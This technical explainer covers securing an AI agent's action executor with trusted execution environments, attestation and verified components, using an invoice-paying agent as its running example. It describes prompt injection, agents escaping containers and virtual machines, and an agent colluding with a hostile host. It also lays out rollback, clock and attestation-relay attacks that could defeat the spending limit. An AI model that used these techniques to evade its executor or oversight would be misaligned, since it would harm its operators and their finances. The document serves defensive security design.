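# Shrinking the trusted computing base of an AI agent's action executor with trusted execution environments and verified components

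## What an action executor is and what has to be trusted for it to work

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using tools to read files and email, run programs and call web services. An action executor is a separate program between the agent and those tools. It checks each proposed action against a policy and carries out the permitted ones with credentials, such as passwords and signing keys, that the agent does not hold. If the agent makes a mistake or someone manipulates it, the damage can't go beyond what the policy allows.

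That protection holds only if the executor works, and the executor relies on other software, hardware and people. Its trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware, software and configuration whose failure could break the security guarantee. For a program on an ordinary server, the TCB is large. Some engineers would shrink it with processor features that shield a program from the rest of the machine. Others would prove mathematically that the code meets its specification, or move the executor to a different computer.

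### How a proposal becomes an effect

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer describes each available operation and its inputs to the model. The model can then produce a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and fills in the inputs. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's code runs the operation (for some tools, Anthropic's servers do), and the result goes back into the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop, in which the application executes the code and sends the output back to the model.

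Every agent has a program that turns text into effects. In the simplest agents, that program runs whatever call arrives. An executor also applies a policy, and it is the only program that holds the keys. Everything on the agent's side of the executor (the agent, its tools, its subagents and the operating system they run on) is called the workload and is treated as untrusted. The host is the machine's operating system, its administrator, and its hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer. When the agent and executor share a server, they run on the same operating system, so the workload and host overlap, which causes much of the difficulty in securing the executor.

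The running example is an office agent that reads a company's email and may pay invoices to vendors on a list, up to a total of $500 a day. The executor holds the bank key, the secret that the bank requires with each payment order. Anyone can email the company, so the agent is open to prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the data it reads as an instruction. The company wants a narrow guarantee that, whatever the workload does, every payment from the account goes to a listed vendor and keeps the day's total at or below $500.

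### Intercept, evaluate, commit

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for what the executor does with each call. The state s is the facts that the policy depends on, and t is a tool call with its arguments. A transition function Δ takes a state and a call and returns the state that would follow. A policy predicate Π takes a state and returns Allow or Block. For the invoice agent, s can be the record of today's payments, and Π(s) is Allow when every payee is on the list and the payments total $500 or less.

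Suppose the record stands at $320 and the agent proposes to pay a listed vendor $240.

1. The executor intercepts the call tₖ and holds it before anything happens.
2. It evaluates the call by projecting the next state, s′ₖ₊₁ = Δ(sₖ, tₖ), which has a total of $560, and applying Π. The answer is Block.
3. It discards the projection, so that sₖ₊₁ = sₖ and the total stays at $320, and returns an error from which the agent can recover. Had the agent proposed $180, the projected total would have been exactly $500. Π would have given Allow, and the executor would have sent the payment and committed the new state, sₖ₊₁ = s′ₖ₊₁.

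The notation treats the payment and the update of the record as one event, but on a real server they are separate steps, and the machine can crash between them. An executor that pays first may crash before it records the payment, and the agent's retry then takes the real total past the limit. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) uses the opposite order. It presents a policy language whose checker runs in Lean, a language that lets programmers attach machine-checked proofs to their functions. The checker deducts from the quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the call fails. If the bank rejects one of the invoice agent's payments, that payment still reduces the day's allowance, which is inconvenient but can't cause an overspend.

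Simultaneous calls cause a similar problem. If two proposals of $180 arrive together and the executor checks both against the same running total of $320, both pass and the day's total reaches $680. The proofs in *Agenra* assume one call at a time, so an executor that relies on them has to queue its calls.

The timing of the decision can also vary. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that holds effects in a staging area and validates them at commit. It argues that authorisation often depends on where data came from, which a monitor can only approximate, so a monitor that can only allow or refuse will either block legitimate work or let attacks through. Holding effects requires the monitor to tell the agent when it refuses one, because otherwise the agent will carry on as though the effect had taken place.

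Π is simple when a policy needs only sums and list lookups. Other policies depend on questions with no definite answer, such as whether a message contains confidential material. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe two messages that a classifier rates as sensitive with probability 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that applies a cutoff of 0.5 to each message separately treats both as harmless and lets the agent send them to an outside service. The chance that at least one is sensitive is 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.70 if they are not. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on the probability of a violation over the whole history, valid under any correlation, and compare it with a single threshold. This accounts for the combined risk, but the guarantee now depends on the classifier. They have to assume that attackers cannot influence its error rate,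 which is a strong assumption for a text classifier that reads mail from strangers.

### The reference monitor and its three requirements

The executor descends from an idea of 1972. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how one computer could serve users with different security clearances. The threat that worried his panel was a legitimate user who writes a program to seize control of the operating system. Their answer was the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any data, device or other program against a list of authorised references. Anderson set three requirements for a mechanism that implements it:

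- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured".

If an attacker can alter the checking mechanism, its decisions are worthless. The mechanism must also check every effect before it occurs, a requirement engineers now call complete mediation. Any programs that run without the check become part of the security apparatus and have to satisfy the requirements themselves. If the mechanism is too big to analyse, nobody can know that it works correctly or that nothing bypasses it.

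Anderson applied the requirements to a computer of the time, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if GCOS III itself counted as the checker, it failed the size requirement, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Attackers had also already broken into it in several exercises.

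The term trusted computing base (TCB) came into use a few years later. A 1979 report by MITRE, an American research organisation, defined it as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system". Later usage also includes hardware, firmware and configuration. A component in the TCB is called "trusted" because the system's security depends on it, even if the component is badly made.

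What belongs in a TCB also depends on the guarantee. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, calls the language model an untrusted code generator but includes its weights and system prompt in the TCB, along with the tool-execution layer, the secret storage and the index of company documents. That makes sense if the guarantee is that the agent as a whole behaves securely. For the $500 limit, the weights can be left out, because an attacker who replaced the entire model would still face the same executor, with the same list and the same sum.

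Recent papers on agent systems claim that their systems meet each of Anderson's requirements. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents ARM (unrelated to the chip designer), a proxy that sits between a model and its tools and speaks the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them. The paper claims complete mediation on the grounds that ARM is the only proxy and the deployment has no other path to the tools. It claims tamper-proofness on the grounds that ARM runs in a separate process from the model, and verifiability on the grounds that a reviewer can test its four deterministic policy layers in isolation. These claims are reasonable, but the first two depend on something outside the proxy. An administrator has to make sure that no other path exists, and the operating system's kernel has to keep the two processes apart. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that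 their own prototype has a weaker boundary, which relies on object identity inside a single Python process and would not contain arbitrary Python code.

### Why a rule in the prompt does not qualify

A developer could more easily write the $500 limit into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, but such a rule meets none of Anderson's requirements.

The developer's rule fails on tampering because the model receives it in the same stream of tokens as the user's request and the attacker's email, and processes them all with the same computation, as Bhattarai and Vu (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. The markers that label a passage as the developer's are tokens too, so an attacker can imitate them. Nothing in the input provides an unforgeable record of where a passage came from. The rule also fails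 on constant invocation because no separate step checks it, and the model can produce a tool call whether or not the rule had any influence. As for size, one would have to analyse the entire model against every email that anyone might write.

Bhattarai and Vu state the argument as a theorem. If a system separates commands from data only by learned judgement of their content, some attacker-written text will have a non-zero probability of passing for a trusted instruction. The proof is a sketch, and it comes close to assuming its conclusion, that every learned boundary has inputs that cross it. It is easier to accept the more modest practical claim that training can lower the rate of successful attacks, perhaps by a great deal, but does not justify claiming that the boundary will hold against text chosen to break it. A second language model that guards the first has the same limitation if it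 reads the same stream.

They have a companion result for a checker outside the model. If the authorisation function is deterministic, correctly implemented and completely mediating, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that it denies. This is nearly true by definition, and all the difficulty is in meeting the conditions. Correct implementation and complete mediation are properties of a real program on a real machine, and the TCB is everything that has to work correctly for them to hold.

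### The starting list for the invoice agent

If the company runs the agent and executor as two ordinary processes on one rented server, each item below can break the $500 guarantee by itself.

| Item in the TCB | A failure that breaks the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Executor code | A parsing bug reads "5,000" as 5 and approves the payment |
| Language runtime | A memory error lets a crafted tool call run as code inside the executor |
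| Libraries | A malicious update to a networking package copies out the bank key |
| Kernel | A flaw gives a program in the workload control of the whole machine |
| Hypervisor | Whoever controls it can read or rewrite the executor's memory |
| Firmware and processor | Code beneath the operating system alters what loads above it |
| Administrators | A person with full access edits the vendor list or resets the day's total |
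| Policy author | The policy checks the vendor's name but not the account number |
| Key store | The workload reads the bank key and pays without the executor |

In several of these rows, the attacker bypasses a check that works correctly. The kernel row is the worst case on a shared machine, because the workload runs directly on that kernel and can attack it with any program the agent can write. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents used misconfigurations and bugs to escape from containers and virtual machines, and an OpenAI report of several such escapes during training. It concludes that controls on an agent are only as strong as the isolation between the agent and its supervisor.

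The executor also has some dependencies that are easy to miss. Because the limit is per day, it needs a clock it can trust. An administrator who moves the clock past midnight gives the agent another $500. The executor also has to store the running total somewhere, which allows rollback, where someone restores a genuine copy from that morning with a total of zero. The tools that built the executor must be trusted too. Anderson wanted compilers free of "trap-doors", or an independent check of their output. Outside the executor, the bank's interface must do what the executor asks and no more.

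The policy author needs particular attention because policies change, and a small edit can have unexpected effects. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task that may delete object A once and object B once. The checker searches its permissions in order, starting with one deletion of B and then one deletion of A. Suppose someone widens the entry for B to cover either object. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened entry, and the checker then blocks the deletion of B. The agent can also now delete A twice, which the original policy forbade. Their system can certify that a revision keeps every declared workflow intact, but the revision may still be unsafe. No checker can enforce a rule that the policy author left out.

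### Removing an item, or justifying it

A designer can improve such a list by removing an item, so that its failure no longer matters, or by keeping the item and gaining better grounds for trusting it. An item is off the list if the $500 limit would still hold with an attacker in full control of that item. Otherwise it is still on the list, however good the evidence that no attacker will ever gain that control.

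Moving the executor to a second machine removes the workload's kernel from the trusted computing base. Even if the agent takes over its own operating system completely, it can reach only a network connection that accepts payment proposals. But the second machine also has a kernel, which must now be trusted. Removing one trusted component often adds another in this way. In the design of Abdollahi and colleagues, which puts agent and executor in separate hardware-protected virtual machines, the host's operating system and hypervisor no longer have to be trusted. The hardware, the platform firmware and everything inside the executor's virtual machine still do, including a kernel, the policy engines, the device backends and the audit service. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on which components it adds as well as which it removes. An attacker may find a kernel much harder to reach when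 it serves a single program through a narrow interface.

Justifying trust in a component doesn't shorten the list of what must be trusted, and can lengthen it. *Agenra* has a proved core, but its designers still count as trusted the Python code that translates policies, the code that carries calls to the core and back, and Lean's compiler and runtime. The core stays in the TCB as well. The company now relies on it because a machine checked a proof about it, rather than because the company tested it, which is a real gain. Anderson had a low opinion of testing by attack. He wrote that if a team of hired attackers fails to break a system, its security is still unknown, and in 1972 he knew of no such team that had failed.

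The distinction matters when a company decides what to pay for. Taking the hypervisor, the kernel and the administrators off the list could still leave it exposed to losing $5,000 through the parsing bug in the code it kept. If it paid only for a proof of that code, an attacker could still steal the key through the kernel.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the main new way to remove components from the trusted computing base. It is a processor feature that shields a program's memory and execution from the host. The most relevant kind here is the confidential virtual machine, which shields a whole virtual machine. Intel sells it as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP, and Arm's design is called CCA. In CCA, a small piece of trusted firmware manages the protected machine's memory mappings. The host still allocates memory and processor time, so it can starve or stop the protected machine, but it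 cannot read or alter the machine's private memory. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code it loaded, lets an outsider check that the right executor is running. The processor and its firmware must still be trusted, and Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantee.

Formal verification is the main way to justify trust in a component. Developers write down in a mathematical language what the program must do, and a proof checker confirms that the code does it for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. For the invoice agent, the specification might be that, after any sequence of calls within a day, the approved amounts sum to at most $500. A component with such a proof is called a verified component. The proof will not catch a rule missing from the specification, and it assumes that everything beneath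 the code works correctly.

Anderson's 1972 development plan contained forerunners of all of today's main approaches. It recommended processors with built-in reference checking, program-proving techniques to tie the code to its model, and exploring an operating system spread across physically separate machines. Today, supporters of hardware isolation would put the executor in a TEE so that the host no longer has to be trusted. Supporters of proof hold that isolation does little good if the isolated code is full of bugs, and they want machine-checked executors and isolation layers. Supporters of ordinary separation would run the executor on another machine, with well-understood tools and no special processor.

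They disagree on four points. The first is how much code must still be correct after each approach is applied. The second is whether the hardware boundary holds against an attacker who can measure timing or physically access the machine. The third is whether every effect passes through the executor. *Kairos* notes that a monitor at the level of tool calls sees only the actions an agent declares, and that a shell command can do much that the call does not show. The fourth is harm through permitted actions. For example, a listed vendor who sends padded invoices with persuasive text can collect $500 every day even if every component in the table works correctly.

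## The case for hardware isolation: taking the host out of the trusted computing base

A hijacked kernel or a dishonest administrator can break the $500 guarantee even if the executor works correctly. Supporters of hardware isolation would therefore run the executor in a TEE, so that nobody who controls the host, including an agent that has broken into it, can read the credentials or alter the check.

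Cloud providers vet their staff and audit their access, but a conventional hypervisor can still read and write all of a customer's memory, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP*. A TEE removes that ability, which is a stronger guarantee than contracts and audits can give.

### How the processor shuts out the host

AMD designed SEV-SNP, its technology for confidential virtual machines, to protect them from a hostile hypervisor. Each chip contains a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which runs its own firmware. When a virtual machine starts, the Secure Processor generates a random encryption key for it and loads the key into the memory controller. The controller then encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypts whatever it reads back. The host never has the encryption key, so an agent that controls the host and searches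 the executor's memory for the bank key finds only ciphertext. The hardware also encrypts the contents of the processor's registers whenever the virtual machine pauses, since they might hold part of the bank key.

Encryption alone wouldn't protect the running total. The host decides which physical page of memory backs each address in the virtual machine. With AMD's earlier designs, the host could copy the encrypted page in the morning, when the total was $0, and put it back in the afternoon without being able to read it. SEV-SNP ensures that a read either returns the last value the executor wrote or fails. Its Reverse Map Table records who owns each physical page, the address at which the page should appear and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. The processor blocks the host from writing to the executor's private pages. If the host puts a different page behind the same address,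 it has to register that page in the table, which always clears the accepted flag. The executor's next read from that address then raises an exception, and its kernel should shut down the virtual machine.

These protections cover memory. Network traffic passes through pages that the virtual machine deliberately shares with the host, so the executor needs an encrypted and authenticated connection (TLS) to the bank.

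The company still has to trust AMD's chip design, firmware and signing keys. It also has to trust whoever houses the server not to attack the hardware physically. In their threat model, Asad and colleagues trust a cloud provider not to do this, even though they don't trust the hypervisor it runs. They also exclude side-channel attacks. Researchers have demonstrated practical physical and side-channel attacks.

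### Protecting one process or a whole virtual machine

Older TEEs protect part of a single program. Intel's SGX, for example, lets a program set up an enclave, a region of memory that the processor closes to all other software, including the operating system. The operating system loads and schedules the enclave but stays outside its boundary. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) describes an enclave's two identities, a hash of its binary and an identifier for its developer.

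An enclave suits an executor that only has to search a list and add up payments, because the trusted software can be little more than the code for those tasks. However, an enclave version is harder to build. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that early TEE applications needed extensive modification and ran much more slowly, whereas a confidential virtual machine runs existing software unchanged. But the virtual machine has a larger TCB. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), its firmware, kernel, startup system, container software and application all have to be sound. A vulnerability in any one of these can defeat the protection.

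AMD's SEV-SNP offers a middle option. It has four privilege levels inside the virtual machine, and a small module at the highest level can hold keys that the machine's own kernel cannot read. An executor could keep the bank key there so that a bug in its kernel would not immediately expose the key. The module would also have to apply the spending check itself, or an attacker who controlled the kernel could use it to sign payments that the check would have blocked.

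### Why the model can stay outside

The executor looks up a vendor and adds some numbers, which any ordinary processor can do without a GPU. The language model usually needs a GPU, but the model is outside the TCB for the $500 limit, so the company can buy it as an online service and replace it later without changing anything in the TEE.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* covers a different case, in which a model's owner runs secret weights on somebody else's servers. The weights and the users' data must then be inside the boundary, along with the confidential GPU that processes them. A company that wanted to hide its email from the host would need the same protection, because a TEE around the executor does not keep what the agent reads private.

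The GPU can remain untrusted even when the policy check is much closer to the model. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes that a model on an ordinary GPU send its scores for each possible next token to a checker in a CPU-based TEE, which rules out tokens that would lead to a forbidden action. Sharma is aiming for a delay below one millisecond but has not yet measured the delay on production hardware. The checker would also allow a harmful action that fits the permitted grammar.

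### From boot to bank key

Memory protection is useful only if the right program is in the protected memory. A hostile host could start a confidential virtual machine with its own version of the executor that lacks the limit, and wait for the company to hand over the bank key. The company uses attestation to avoid this.

Suppose that the company keeps the bank key on a key server in its own office and rents a SEV-SNP machine for the executor.

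1. **Boot.** The host supplies the executor's image (firmware, kernel and program), and the Secure Processor loads it into protected memory page by page.
2. **Measure.** The Secure Processor updates a running hash for each page. If pᵢ is the page's contents, aᵢ its address and mᵢ its type and permissions, then dᵢ₊₁ = H(dᵢ, H(pᵢ), aᵢ, mᵢ), where H is the hash function SHA-384. Any change to a byte, an address or the order of loading changes the final value, which is the measurement.
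3. **Prepare the report.** The executor generates a key pair in its protected memory, with public half K. It loads the policy and computes the policy's hash h. The key server sends it a nonce n, a random number that the server has never used before.
4. **Sign.** The executor asks the Secure Processor for a report and supplies r = H(n, K, h). Hashing the three together is necessary because the field for such data holds only 64 bytes. The Secure Processor signs a report containing r, the measurement, the firmware version and various settings. Its signing key comes from secrets that AMD fuses into each chip.
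5. **Verify.** The key server checks that the signature leads back to AMD's root certificate, of which it keeps its own copy. It compares the measurement with the value it expects, rejects old firmware and confirms that debugging is off. It then recomputes r from the nonce it sent and from the values of K and h that came with the report, and checks that h is the hash of the current policy.
6. **Release.** The key server encrypts the bank key under K and sends it. The message travels through the host, but only the executor can decrypt it.

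Leaving out the code hash would allow the attack from the start of this example, because a modified executor on genuine AMD hardware also gets a genuine signature.

The policy needs its own hash because the measurement covers only what the Secure Processor loads at launch. If the executor reads its vendor list from disk afterwards, the host can substitute a list that includes the host's own account without changing the measurement. The company could build the list into the image instead, but then it would have to update the key server's expected measurement every time it added a vendor.

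A fresh nonce makes each report usable only once, so the host can't reuse an old one. An old report would often be useless anyway, because the key server would encrypt the bank key under an old K whose private half disappeared when that virtual machine stopped. But if an attacker had extracted that private key, perhaps through a bug the company has since fixed, then without the nonce the matching report would remain usable for as long as the key server accepted that version.

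The public key is the easiest field to overlook. If the report contains only the nonce, the host can pass the nonce to the real executor, get back a valid report and forward it with its own public key. The key server then encrypts the bank key for the attacker. *TEE Anchor* (2026) therefore classes protocols that bind only a nonce as weak. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, describe a family of such attacks, in which a client accepts a substitute endpoint that reads its secrets and relays its requests to the genuine service, so that everything appears to work. They also warn that an attacker who obtains a long-lived private key, endorsed by both past and future reports, can impersonate the TEE from an ordinary computer. Their own system therefore attests the temporary key of each new connection. Trask and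 colleagues take the simpler precaution of using a new key pair at every boot, which limits how long a stolen key stays useful.

The large cloud providers already sell this kind of conditional release. Amazon's AWS runs a key service that accepts an attestation document with a decryption request and returns the result encrypted under the public key in that document. According to AWS's documentation, the customer can write a rule that refuses the request unless the measurements match listed values. That rule compares only measurements, so a company that relied on it alone would have to build its vendor list into the image. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes an equivalent service that releases a key from a hardware security module to an attested TEE, under conditions the customer sets when creating the key. Microsoft's *Azure Key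 Vault secure key release policy grammar* specifies that the service encrypts the key under a TEE-owned public key that must appear in the attestation claims. These services save the company from writing its own verifier, which is easy to get wrong. They also become part of the TCB, because a faulty verifier could give the bank key to anyone.

### What a valid report proves

A valid report shows that a genuine AMD processor, with a stated firmware version, launched a particular set of bytes, and that the resulting virtual machine supplied a particular value of r. The company can connect those bytes to source code only if it can rebuild the image exactly, because even a different timestamp in one file changes the measurement. Trask and colleagues therefore build every layer above the vendor's firmware deterministically from public source.

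The report doesn't show that the code is correct. If the executor reads "5,000" as 5, the Secure Processor will measure the faulty program and sign the report as usual. The report also describes the program only as it was at launch, so the measurement doesn't change if an attacker later takes over the executor through a crafted tool call. Asad and colleagues note that an attacker who exploits the virtual machine before it requests a report could use the report to authenticate a key they control. A new report is therefore not evidence that a running executor is still uncompromised. Restarting from the measured image gives the company somewhat better evidence, but the restarted executor will still have the same bug.

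### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built and measured a working system of this general kind in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They addressed a slightly different problem, in which a developer offers an agent online and claims that a safety filter checks its answers, but may be lying. Users can't inspect the agent because its prompts and configuration are trade secrets.

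The proposed solution is an open-source wrapper program that contains the guardrail. It runs in an AWS Nitro Enclave, an isolated virtual machine with its own small Linux kernel. The enclave measures the wrapper first, and the wrapper then loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover. The agent's configuration offers only one route to a language model, through a local proxy inside the enclave, so the proxy can apply the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. For input x and response r, the enclave can sign a document containing the wrapper's measurement and Hash(x, r). A user who has the public source code can check that this wrapper produced this response. The language model (GPT-5.1 in the experiments) was an outside service.

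Running in the enclave made the guardrails and response generation 25% to 38% slower. Producing an attestation took about 100 milliseconds and checking one took about 5. These figures are rough because the times varied a lot between requests. On one dataset, the mean response time in the enclave was 2.8 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.7. The enclave has to keep its whole system in memory, so it needed a larger server at $0.192 an hour, or roughly $140 a month. That is 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary instance that could run the same agent, which costs about $8 a month. The invoice executor would need an attestation only when it starts, not for every payment, so the delay would hardly matter.

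Jin and colleagues also tested tampering by changing a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification caught every change. This shows that they connected the cryptography properly, but it isn't much evidence of security against a determined attacker, who would look for a way around the guardrail that leaves the signed data intact.

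They warn against advertising proof of guardrail as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. A malicious developer can study the public guardrail, find text that gets past it, and still present a valid proof. They also warn that the unmeasured agent could exploit a flaw in the wrapper, for instance by running commands inside the enclave, and suggest loading only prompts that cannot execute. The invoice design avoids this second risk because the agent never enters the TEE.

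The design relies on the AWS hypervisor to measure the code and protect the enclave's keys. This removes the developer who rents the server from the TCB but leaves the hypervisor in it. Removing the hypervisor too requires something like SEV-SNP or Intel TDX.

### Stopping, delaying and changing the clock

The host can still stop the executor, deny it resources, or cut its network connection. Trask and colleagues describe the ability to turn an enclave off as the one special privilege of whoever hosts it. For the invoice agent, this is mostly an inconvenience, because a stopped executor makes no payments. The same interruption would be much more serious if the executor had to shut a valve in an emergency.

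Selective delay is more dangerous because the host can hold back an update that removes a fraudulent vendor from the list while the executor goes on paying that vendor. In Sharma's design, each policy approval expires after a set period (60 seconds in the medical example), and the system halts if it can't renew the approval. With a 60-second limit, the host can delay a removal by about a minute at most, though it can still stop all payments by blocking renewals.

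The host can also pause the executor between checking a payment and sending it. Suppose the executor approves $500 at 23:59 and the host freezes it until after midnight. The payment goes out on the new day, when the agent has another $500 to spend, so $1,000 can leave the account in one day. An accurate clock doesn't prevent this, because the executor read the time correctly before the pause. Payment orders that expire at midnight would prevent it if the bank enforces the expiry.

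Setting the clock forward is even simpler. SGX leaves the time source outside the TCB, and Intel deprecated its trusted-time function in 2020. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) examines a proposed replacement, Triad, in which several enclaves keep time together and calibrate themselves against a remote time server. The host can't read or forge the calibration messages, but it can delay some of them, which distorts an enclave's estimate of how fast its local counter runs and lets the attacker speed up that enclave's clock. Since honest enclaves adopt the latest timestamp they receive, a single compromised machine can push all their clocks arbitrarily far into the future. An executor that relied on Triad would release another $500 each time its clock falsely reached midnight. A later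 protocol, *TriHaRd* (2025), is designed to be more resilient.

Confidential virtual machines do better here. Intel TDX protects the processor's time counter from the hypervisor, and AMD's Secure TSC feature does the same. But Asad and colleagues' account implies that an AMD report does not directly show whether Secure TSC is on, so the executor's startup code would have to check. A counter also measures only elapsed time, so the executor still has to get the date from a source it can authenticate.

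### Rolling back the spending counter

The Reverse Map Table stops the host from restoring an old page of memory, but nothing comparable protects the disk, where the executor saves its running total to a file in case of a crash. The executor can encrypt the file and add an authentication code so that the host can neither read nor alter it, but the host can still keep old copies.

Suppose the file records $0 spent at nine in the morning and the host makes a copy. By five o'clock, the agent has spent its $500 and the executor refuses further payments. The host crashes the virtual machine, restores the morning's file and restarts. The executor boots from the correct image, passes attestation and receives the bank key. It decrypts the file, finds the authentication code valid and reads a total of $0, so the agent can spend another $500. With k such rollbacks in a day, the loss can reach $500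 × (k + 1), even though every component inside the TEE has worked as designed.

Chu and colleagues describe the same attack on a program that limits password guesses. They point out that the recovering program can't tell the attack from an ordinary crash, because the crash erased the only up-to-date record in protected memory. *Chimera* (2026) calls the missing property state continuity, which means that after an interruption, a program resumes in the state it had before.

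One remedy is a monotonic counter, a number that can only go up. Before each payment, the executor advances the counter, saves the new total with the counter's new value, and then pays. When it restarts, it accepts the file only if the saved value matches the counter. After four payments, the counter is four higher than the value in the morning's file, so the executor rejects that file. If the machine crashes after advancing the counter but before saving the file, the executor won't start until someone at the company reconciles the total with the bank, which is inconvenient but safe.

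The counter must be kept where the host can't reset it. Commercial TEEs rarely provide such a counter, according to *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), and Briongos and colleagues report that hardware counters are unavailable for SGX in the cloud.

Counters can also fail if the host runs two copies of the executor at once. SGX cannot distinguish enclaves that run the same binary on the same machine, and each can decrypt what the others save. Briongos and colleagues analysed 72 SGX applications and found 14 vulnerable to such cloning, including 3 that already used a monotonic counter against rollback. If two invoice executors start from the same file and read the counter only at startup, each will allow $500. To prevent this, the executor has to advance the counter at every payment and stop if the result isn't exactly the next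 number, which would mean another copy has moved it. The key server can help by withholding the bank key while an earlier executor may still be running.

Replication can restore lost data as well as reveal the loss. Chu and colleagues' system, Rollbaccine, copies disk writes to other machines and recovers the latest state from them after a rollback. It added at most 19% overhead in most of their tests, but much more for a mail-server workload that constantly forced data to disk. Either overhead would matter little for an executor that makes a few payments a day. The program must still force each new total to disk before it pays. Otherwise the host can crash the program after a payment but before the write takes effect, and the new total is lost without a rollback.

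For a single spending limit, a ledger outside the host is probably simpler. The executor requests a $180 reservation, the ledger adds it to the day's total if the limit allows, and only then does the executor pay. Restoring an old disk doesn't reset the total because the total isn't stored there, and two copies of the executor share the same $500 limit. The ledger can also supply the date. It could run on the company's key server, which the company already trusts with the bank key, or the bank could enforce the daily limit itself. Either way, the limit depends on a second machine that the host doesn't control.

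## Systems that place agents under a hardware-isolated enforcer

Running only the invoice executor in a TEE leaves the agent's email and prompts exposed to the host. A company that wants to hide them has to run the agent in a TEE as well, and then decide how to separate it from the executor. If both share one confidential virtual machine, an agent that takes over the kernel also takes over the executor, and the hardware continues to shield the compromised machine from outside access.

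Three recent prototypes differ in how they separate the agent from other components. Airlock runs the agent and the executor in separate confidential virtual machines. Omega runs both in the same one, at different privilege levels. AgenTEE separates the agent from the language model and from the applications it uses, but has no executor to check what the agent does.

### Airlock: two machines side by side

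Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft built Airlock on Arm CCA. They assume that the agent may be malicious from the start or become so through something it reads, and that it already controls the kernel of its own virtual machine. They also assume that the host's operating system and hypervisor are hostile and may be helping the agent. This adversary is stronger than the one in *Kairos*, which also allows for a fully adversarial agent but trusts the host.

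Airlock adapts OpenShell, Nvidia's software for confining agents. OpenShell's supervisor checks each network connection the agent tries to open, and its broker, a small process that runs beside the agent, forwards these attempts to the supervisor. The two normally run in separate containers on one kernel. Airlock moves the supervisor into its own confidential virtual machine and leaves the broker, the agent, its tools and its subagents in the workload's machine. Two virtual devices, a socket and a file system, connect the machines and carry all the workload's network and file traffic. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex can run unmodified.

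### Following a network request and a file request

Suppose the invoice agent wants to contact the bank.

1. The agent opens a connection. The broker intercepts the system call and forwards it over the socket device to the supervisor in the other machine.
2. The supervisor compares the destination and the type of HTTP request with the network policy, and refuses anything the policy doesn't allow.
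3. If this is a new HTTPS connection, a gate in the supervisor's machine holds it until an outside ledger has confirmed a record of it.
4. The connection leaves through the supervisor's own network card. The supervisor puts the real credential into the request and relays the data in both directions.

An attacker who controls the workload's kernel can replace the broker and invent requests. This gives them no extra access, because the supervisor applies the same check to every request and only the supervisor opens outside connections for the workload. The supervisor also initiates the connection to the broker and accepts none from the workload.

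Suppose the agent wants to read an invoice from disk. The workload's machine has no disk of its own and gets its entire file system from the other machine. Its kernel turns the read into a request in FUSE, a Linux protocol for file systems that run as ordinary programs, and places it in memory that the two machines share. On the other machine, a program passes the request to a policy engine, whose rules grant read or write access to a path and everything beneath it. If the engine allows the request, the program performs the operation and puts the answer in the shared memory. The program refuses to follow symbolic links that lead out of the workload's directory, so a crafted path can't reach the supervisor's files.

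The file check appears to have a weakness. The engine chooses which rules apply to a request based on its user ID, which the workload's kernel supplies. Rules fixed before the workload starts cover the workload's root processes, while the user's own file policy covers only the agent's account. An attacker who controlled the kernel could apparently label the agent's requests as coming from root, so that only the fixed rules applied. A company that wanted a file restriction to survive a kernel takeover would be wise to put it in the fixed rules.

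### Memory that only two machines can reach

A confidential virtual machine normally shares memory with the host for input and output. An agent colluding with the host could use this memory to send secrets out without involving the supervisor, so Airlock takes the shared memory away.

Each machine's policy identifies the other machine by its measurement. CCA's trusted firmware checks that the two policies agree with each other and with its own measurements. It then maps a region of memory, 32 MB in the experiments, into only these two machines. It also removes any memory that the workload was sharing with the host and refuses later requests to share more. Neither machine can change its policy afterwards, so the restriction remains even if an attacker takes over the workload's kernel. The attestation report covers this arrangement, so an outsider can confirm that the workload shares memory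 with only one other machine before trusting the pair with a secret.

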